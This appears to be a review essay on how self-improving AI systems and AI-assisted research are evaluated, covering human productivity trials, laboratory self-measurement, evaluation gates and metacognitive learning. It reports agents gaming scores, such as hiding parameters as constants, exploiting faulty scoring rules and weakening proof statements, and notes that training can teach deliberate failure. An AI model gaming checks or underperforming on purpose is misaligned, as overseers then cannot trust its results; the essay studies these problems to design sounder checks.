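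Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE², a system in which one research agent rewrites another's code. In an eight-day run, an agent designed by people made 99 proposals, and the score used to decide which ones to keep rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agents being revised never saw that score, but it could not serve as an independent check because it had been used to select them. So the researchers tested the final agent on four other benchmarks, where it matched or beat the human-designed agent.

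Srikanth and colleagues then asked whether an improved agent was also better at making improvements. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and used it as the starting system for six new runs of 50 steps. That agent proposed the changes in three of the runs, and the human-designed agent proposed them in the other three. The average final score was 0.780 in the runs with the improved agent and 0.782 in those with the human-designed one. The runs with the improved agent reached their final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but Srikanth and colleagues call the whole result inconclusive.

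Three runs per agent are too few to detect a small difference. If final scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.008. Detecting a true difference of 0.005 four times out of five would then take about 63 runs per agent. The final scores also came from the same measure used to select the changes, so a full test would have to evaluate the winner of every run on outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues say this would be prohibitively costly.

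### When the judge is a person

People can judge work that no program can check, but they also misjudge what AI has contributed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools.

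The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Even after doing the work themselves, they got the direction of the effect wrong, possibly because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Outside experts also got the direction wrong, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

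We can infer little about current tools from the slowdown. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for returning programmers and 4% for newcomers, though neither result was statistically reliable. METR considers even these estimates weak evidence, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. It thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

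The programmers' forecasts may still have been useful for comparing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the second trial and estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People can misjudge the size of an effect but still have some idea of where it will be largest, which resembles the difference between calibration and discrimination in AI systems.

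People also overrate the work they do with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They solved 13.0 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study had solved 9.5 without help, and ChatGPT alone solved 13.7. Participants' average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Those who knew more about AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

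A second experiment with 452 people found the same pattern, even though it offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, so they had little chance to discover its mistakes.

People don't always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Their predictions were too low by 0.5 to 0.9 of a question on average, whether or not they had worked with AI beforehand.

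Human judges can also share a model judge's blind spots. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. If a coding assistant learned to write long explanations because its model judge favoured them, a human reviewer might approve its work for the same reason. Koch argues that the errors of people and AI systems can then compound instead of cancelling out. A person who runs the code is a much more independent check than one who only reads the assistant's account of it.

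### Laboratories' measures of their own research

AI laboratories mostly use their own data to judge how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this speedup requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That is a good reason to publish internal measurements, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

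Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its model research and development relied on ratings from the company's own models. The work was real, so the main concern is whether the models rated it accurately. They might underestimate Claude's share, or overestimate it because the records contain so much of Claude's writing or because they favour their own family.

Small errors can greatly change such an estimate. If Claude had led 14% of the work, a rater that recognised all of it and wrongly credited Claude with leading one in eight of the other tasks would report about 25%. A change in the rating model between two estimates could also look like a change in Claude's role. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by giving every new rating model the same set of old cases. The sample is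 worth the effort, since human coding lowered one of the main figures in Chen and colleagues' audit from 60% to 45%.

Other internal measures have different weaknesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Agreement is a useful measure only if the researcher usually chose well, and it cannot show whether Claude had the better idea when they disagreed. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, 130 employees estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic believed the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial is a good reason for that caution.

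### The price of independence

Testing 50 versions on 100 tasks takes 5,000 attempts, and each repetition of the whole process takes another 5,000. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system designed to avoid most of these attempts. ELITE makes several separate changes to the same parent version, reads the resulting code, and combines the changes that look compatible, without ever using task scores to decide what to keep.

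ELITE improves an agent without using task scores to guide its choices, so the tasks can still serve as an independent test at the end. On 60 software repairs, it raised the success rate from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but both used task scores throughout and took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE. Without those scores, however, ELITE cannot detect a change that runs properly but makes the agent worse. It also still needed some outside checks, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed the automatic tests of whether each new program worked at all.

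Strict checks also reject useful changes. The evenly split error budget lost about two thirds of the available gain, and the strict rule that Wang and colleagues tested often rejected the best version. If developers can get more test tasks, strict checks will reject fewer useful changes.

An independent check is often unavailable when no program can verify the answer. Of the 90 studies in the audit, 25 covered open-ended tasks at least in part. Only one of these relied on human raters alone for its final evaluation, four relied on a model judge alone, and 15 combined several kinds of grader. The other five reported no evaluation beyond the development tasks. In some sciences, replicating a result may take months, and a self-improving system could make hundreds of changes in that time.

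When expert time is scarce, developers can use it to correct the scores of a cheaper model judge. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 16 points on 1,000 tasks. Experts then mark a random 100 of those tasks and find a gain of 2 points, where the judge's scores showed 17. The judge overstated the gain on that sample by 15 points, so the best estimate for the full set is 16 minus 15, or 1 point. With only 100 expert-marked tasks, that estimate could still be wrong by several points. The correction also goes out of date as the system learns to exploit new weaknesses in the judge. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against a reference on outputs that the system produced after optimisation, when those weaknesses are most likely to show.

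## How much self-assessment should be left to the system?

Independent checks take time and money, and people have to design them. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that this reliance on people will eventually hold self-improving systems back. They divide the oversight of learning, which they call metacognitive learning, into knowledge, planning and evaluation. Knowledge covers what the learner can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning are available. Planning means deciding what to learn and how, and evaluation means tracking progress and judging whether the plan worked.

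Each part is intrinsic if the system makes the decisions while it learns, and extrinsic if people or a fixed mechanism they designed make them. For example, the coding assistant's planning is extrinsic if developers pick its practice tasks, but intrinsic if the assistant does, even if people instructed it to pick them.

### The argument for handing over more

Liu and van der Schaar's argument runs roughly as follows:

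1. Every self-improving system needs knowledge, planning and evaluation. In current systems, people supply most of these in advance, as fixed tasks, methods and measures of success.
2. A fixed arrangement fails when the tasks change. Training on reasoning that led to correct answers suits mathematics but may not suit fine motor skills, so people have to step in again.
3. A fixed arrangement also fails when the system outgrows it, just as an athlete who has mastered the basics needs subtler coaching.
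4. Language models already have many of the abilities they would need to take over.
5. Lasting, general self-improvement therefore requires systems that assess and plan their own learning.

There is good evidence that a change of task can break a fixed loop. Zhang and colleagues built Hyperagents by extending the Darwin Gödel Machine, which looks for improvements using fixed instructions designed for coding. They tried several versions on two other tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are medians of five runs on unseen tasks:

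| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions people rewrote for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, improver fixed at its first version | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, improver able to edit itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The coding instructions failed on both tasks until people rewrote them. Hyperagents had no such help and scored higher than the rewritten version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of its progress was trivial, because the initial agent scored zero on paper review for answering in the wrong format.

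Liu and van der Schaar claim that systems outgrow fixed mechanisms, and they cite Song and colleagues, whose models stopped gaining after two or three rounds of filtering their own answers. The example fits awkwardly because those models were their own judges. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) provides a better one. It compares coding agents that edit themselves with agents that the initial version edits throughout. On software repairs, 43% of self-edits produced a working agent in the first half of the run and 55% in the second. With the fixed editor, the share fell from 42% to 23%. But better agents' edits did not raise scores by more, so the advantage of self-editing was that it broke fewer agents.

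The claim that models already have the necessary abilities is the weakest. Liu and van der Schaar cite models that can sort mathematics problems by the method each requires and pick out useful training tasks, but acknowledge that models also hallucinate and are confused about which tools they have. In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues conclude that poor calibration and overconfidence often make it harder for models to track their own progress.

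### Three systems with growing control

Liu and van der Schaar illustrate their position with three systems. In STaR, from 2022, people decide almost everything. The model attempts problems with known answers, sometimes with the answer as a hint, and trains on the reasoning that led to the right answer. It does not assess its own abilities or change its method.

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its next task based on what it can already do and stores each new skill as a short program. It outperformed agents that followed set curricula, including a curriculum designed by experts. However, it learns every skill in the same way. It also measures progress partly by the items it has crafted, which the game records independently of the agent's self-assessment.

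In Generative Agents, characters in a sandbox like the game The Sims reflect on their experiences and change their plans as a result. But they are not trying to get better at solving problems, so the example provides little evidence about whether reflection would help a system improve.

Liu and van der Schaar think these cases suggest that progress lasts longer when systems control more of their own learning, but they say the idea needs systematic study. The three systems differ in almost every other way. Only Voyager's comparison with an expert curriculum tests who should make a decision, and it covers choosing what to practise, not judging whether the practice worked.

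Liu and van der Schaar do not want people to hand over everything to the system, because on its own it could get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift away from human values. People might instead set goals and limits while the system manages its learning within them, or hand over decisions gradually as it proves trustworthy. Liu and van der Schaar also want people to be able to trace why a system chose a change. They would confine trial-and-error learning to sandboxes until monitoring and ways to intervene are robust.

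### The records that Hyperagents made for itself

The improver in Hyperagents started with a single instruction, to modify any part of the code. Over many rounds it built its own tools for evaluation, including a tracker that compares the average score of the last five versions with that of the five before:

$$\text{trend}_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}s_{t-i} \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=5}^{9}s_{t-i}$$

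Here $s_t$ is the score of version $t$. The trend is a steadier form of the learning-progress rule, which subtracts one score from the next. If each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the standard error is 7.1 points for the difference between two scores and 3.2 points for the trend.

The improver also kept notes. In one, it wrote that version 55 had judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, and that version 64 had judged 61% correctly with a better balance. In another, it wrote that version 66 had fallen to 52% because that version accepted 94% of papers. The improver attributed this to an over-correction and aimed for 62% to 64% in the next version. In another case, a check it had written found that 99% of predictions were acceptances and that accuracy was 49%. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

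*Meta-TTL* (2026) found a related skill when it optimised instructions for helping agents learn from repeated attempts. The optimised instructions told the system to work out whether a failure came from bad advice or from not following good advice. For example, rewriting the coding assistant's checklist will not help if the assistant ignores it.

The notes in Hyperagents were useful because they summarised evidence from outside the system. The accuracy figures came from comparing predictions with the conferences' actual decisions, and the system could not edit the evaluator, the tasks or the underlying model. The system could still draw wrong conclusions from these figures. If each figure came from 100 papers, version 55 ranked as the most accurate because it predicted the decisions on two more papers correctly than the next best version.

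Zhang and colleagues credit such tools for the improver's success on new tasks. When they moved only the improver to grading olympiad mathematics, the gain after 50 rounds was 0.62. It was 0.10 when they moved only the part that performs the task, and 0.63 when they moved both. But they moved the improver as a whole, so this result does not show how much the tracker or the notes contributed. In longer runs of 200 rounds, in which the improver could keep changing, agents with the inherited tools reached 0.64 and those without them reached 0.61, a difference too small to be reliable. The inherited tools may therefore help early progress more than they improve the final result.

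Letting the system write its own rule for choosing parents was less successful. The average test score on paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### The case for a judge outside the loop

He et al., by contrast, expect rewards from outside the model to sustain improvement for longer. They argue that a compiler does not get worse at checking programs as the model writing them improves, and that a proof checker such as Lean does not hallucinate. A judge that is part of the training loop, however, changes with the model. In their majority-vote experiment, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

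But a checker can stay reliable while its score becomes a worse guide to what developers want. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that tried to build the smallest possible neural network for adding ten-digit numbers. It appeared to reach one parameter by rewriting four others as constants in the program. The network still added correctly, but the rule for counting parameters left out those constants. Under a stricter rule, the count was five.

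Proof checking has a similar weakness. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for building agents with machine-checked guarantees, warns that an agent could pass the check by weakening the statement it has to prove or by adding an assumption. It recommends that someone other than the optimiser hold the specification and the criteria.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that automatic checks also have a limit in principle. Suppose the current program $p$ outputs 0, and a better program would output 1. A gate $V(p,q)$ returns 1 to accept a proposed replacement $q$ and 0 to reject it. Someone can write a $q$ that runs the gate on $p$ and $q$ and outputs the opposite verdict, $1 - V(p,q)$. If the gate accepts this $q$, it outputs 0 and is no better than $p$; if the gate rejects it, it outputs 1 and would have been an improvement.

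If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement. So no gate that always returns a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. This is a worst-case result, and useful gates can still exist. A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

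A time limit defeats this trick, because $q$ cannot finish running the gate before its own time is up. But it creates another problem, which Moser and colleagues demonstrate with a sequence of programs. Here is their construction with ten tasks:

| Round | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved with enough time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
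| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes one slow solution fast and destroys another. The gate accepts all five changes because the measured score rises every time, yet the final program can solve only half of what the original could. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss.

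Their theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, because a person is not a program that always returns a verdict. It therefore does not rule out relying on human judgement, but it does not show that human judgement is reliable either. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Let the system propose and something else decide

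The experiments that favour giving systems more control let them choose tasks or edit their own methods, while the warnings about self-assessment mostly concern who decides whether a change worked. A system can therefore have wide control over what it tries without much control over what counts as success. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines such an arrangement, in which the system may change its own improvement procedure, but that procedure cannot read, train on or modify the independent evaluator.

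Errors in self-assessment do less harm when the system only chooses which changes to test and an outside test determines which ones are kept. Suppose the coding assistant has ideas for 40 changes, eight of which would help, and its developers can test only ten. If its forecasts are worthless, the ten it picks will include two good changes on average. If its forecasts are informative, they might include five. A bad forecast therefore wastes tests and misses good changes, but it does not by itself put a useless change into the system.

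In Ganesan's Infinity Machine, an agent proposes one edit to the system's prompts, tools or procedures, gives its evidence and predicts which tasks the edit will fix. A program called the kernel, which the agent cannot change, then tests the edit. The kernel rejects the edit if scores fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, or if costs rise by more than half. It holds any edit with a gain above 0.3 for human review, because a jump that large is suspicious. It also compares the predictions with the results, and an agent whose predictions keep failing gets fewer chances to propose edits.

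The evidence so far is more about the gate than the predictions. Only one set of changes that the system derived itself went through the full test. It raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and left it at 1.000 on the other, but it doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. The agent that makes predictions proposed nothing in that session. Ganesan concludes there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself.

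The project also gives a reason to keep reading agents' self-reports, which can be useful leads even when they are too unreliable to settle whether a change worked. Agents exploited faulty scoring rules four times, and in two of those cases their notes or final messages described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores.

Separating the roles did not catch every mistake. In one run, an agent also wrote the scoring program, for a problem that asked for a sorting procedure with as few comparisons as possible. The program ranked solutions in reverse order, so a record-breaking solution would have ranked below the existing record. It passed its test cases and rejected all 23 invalid solutions that a second agent used to try to trick it, and a third agent confirmed the final result. These checks tested whether the program recognised valid solutions, but not whether it ranked better ones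 higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task.

A system's evaluator sometimes has to change because the work it evaluates has changed. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) reviews systems that update their evaluators, including JarvisEvo, an image-editing system that calibrates its evaluator against human scores before using it for further training. The human scores let the evaluator learn while tying it to judgments from outside the system. As the model's output changes, developers would need new human scores to know whether the calibration still holds.

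### What the comparison with people requires

The comparison with human learners holds only if the system judges itself by indirect signs, those signs can mislead it, and its decisions depend on the resulting judgement. The system does not need to have feelings or use the same signs as people.

Steyvers and Peters draw a parallel between how people and models arrive at confidence. Koriat has proposed that people feel confident when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, and developers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree. The parallel is loose, since people would have to do this in their own heads, while developers usually do the counting for a model. Steyvers and Peters also suggest that a model may not evaluate its answer separately unless something prompts it to. A self-improvement loop prompts the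 model for this evaluation in every round.

It is well established that cues can mislead models. Models became more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own reply instead of the user's message, although the wording was identical. Artificially lowering their confidence made them decline more questions, which is direct evidence that confidence affects what models do. There is less evidence about decisions to keep or discard a change, because most published systems base those decisions on benchmark results.

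One general conclusion from the human research carries over to models: a learner with poor signs of its progress makes poor choices, and better signs help only if the learner has some control over its learning. Predicting which signs will mislead a particular model, and by how much, requires experiments on models.

### Copies, training and forgetting

Developers can copy an AI system, change one copy and test both on the same tasks, which they couldn't do with a human student. Zhang and colleagues combined the improver from one system with the task-solving part of another, which is like giving a student someone else's study habits without changing what the student knows.

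Developers can often copy the system and run the later test, so the system has much less need to predict its own future performance. The test should still resemble the eventual use, as research on people found, because a copy tested on the wrong tasks gives a misleading result. Copies also share the original's blind spots, so having one mark another's work is not an independent check. Results from copies still vary by chance. When Zhang and colleagues moved only the task-solving part, the median gain was 0.10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.56. Developers therefore need several runs, which are expensive if each one involves training a large model.

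Training can make a useful sign of correctness useless by rewarding it. This danger has no close human equivalent, because a sign usually stays about as reliable as it was, however much a student relies on it. Suppose half of a model's solutions are long, and 70% of the long solutions are correct, compared with 50% of the short ones. Length is then a useful sign. If training rewards length, the model may learn to pad every solution without solving any more problems. All its solutions are then long, 60% are correct as before, and length no longer helps separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

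The finding that invalid signs lead people to make bad decisions therefore applies more strongly to AI systems that train on their own judgement. In the experiments on type size, people's average overconfidence disappeared after a test or two, but this finding is harder to apply to AI systems. A model that trains on repeated test scores may instead learn to raise the scores, and even a reward for calibrated confidence can teach it to fail on purpose.

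Models also forget differently from people. People forget over time, and spacing out their study helps partly because recalling something takes more effort after a delay. A model with fixed parameters gives the same range of answers next month as it does today. It loses abilities when further training overwrites them, which is known as catastrophic forgetting, or when new instructions interfere with old ones. He and colleagues cite research that links forgetting to how far training moves a model from its original probabilities. Developers can limit the loss by mixing old examples into new training or penalising large changes, but Liu and van der Schaar consider it an open question whether these methods can support improvement over long periods.

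The advice that people should space out practice and make recall effortful does not automatically apply to AI. Mixing old examples into training resembles spaced review but relies on a different process. The distinction between immediate performance and lasting ability still applies, however. People should be tested after enough time has passed for forgetting to begin, but for an AI system, the number of changes since the last test matters more than the time elapsed. Developers should therefore retest old skills after each round of training, even if the rounds are only an hour apart.
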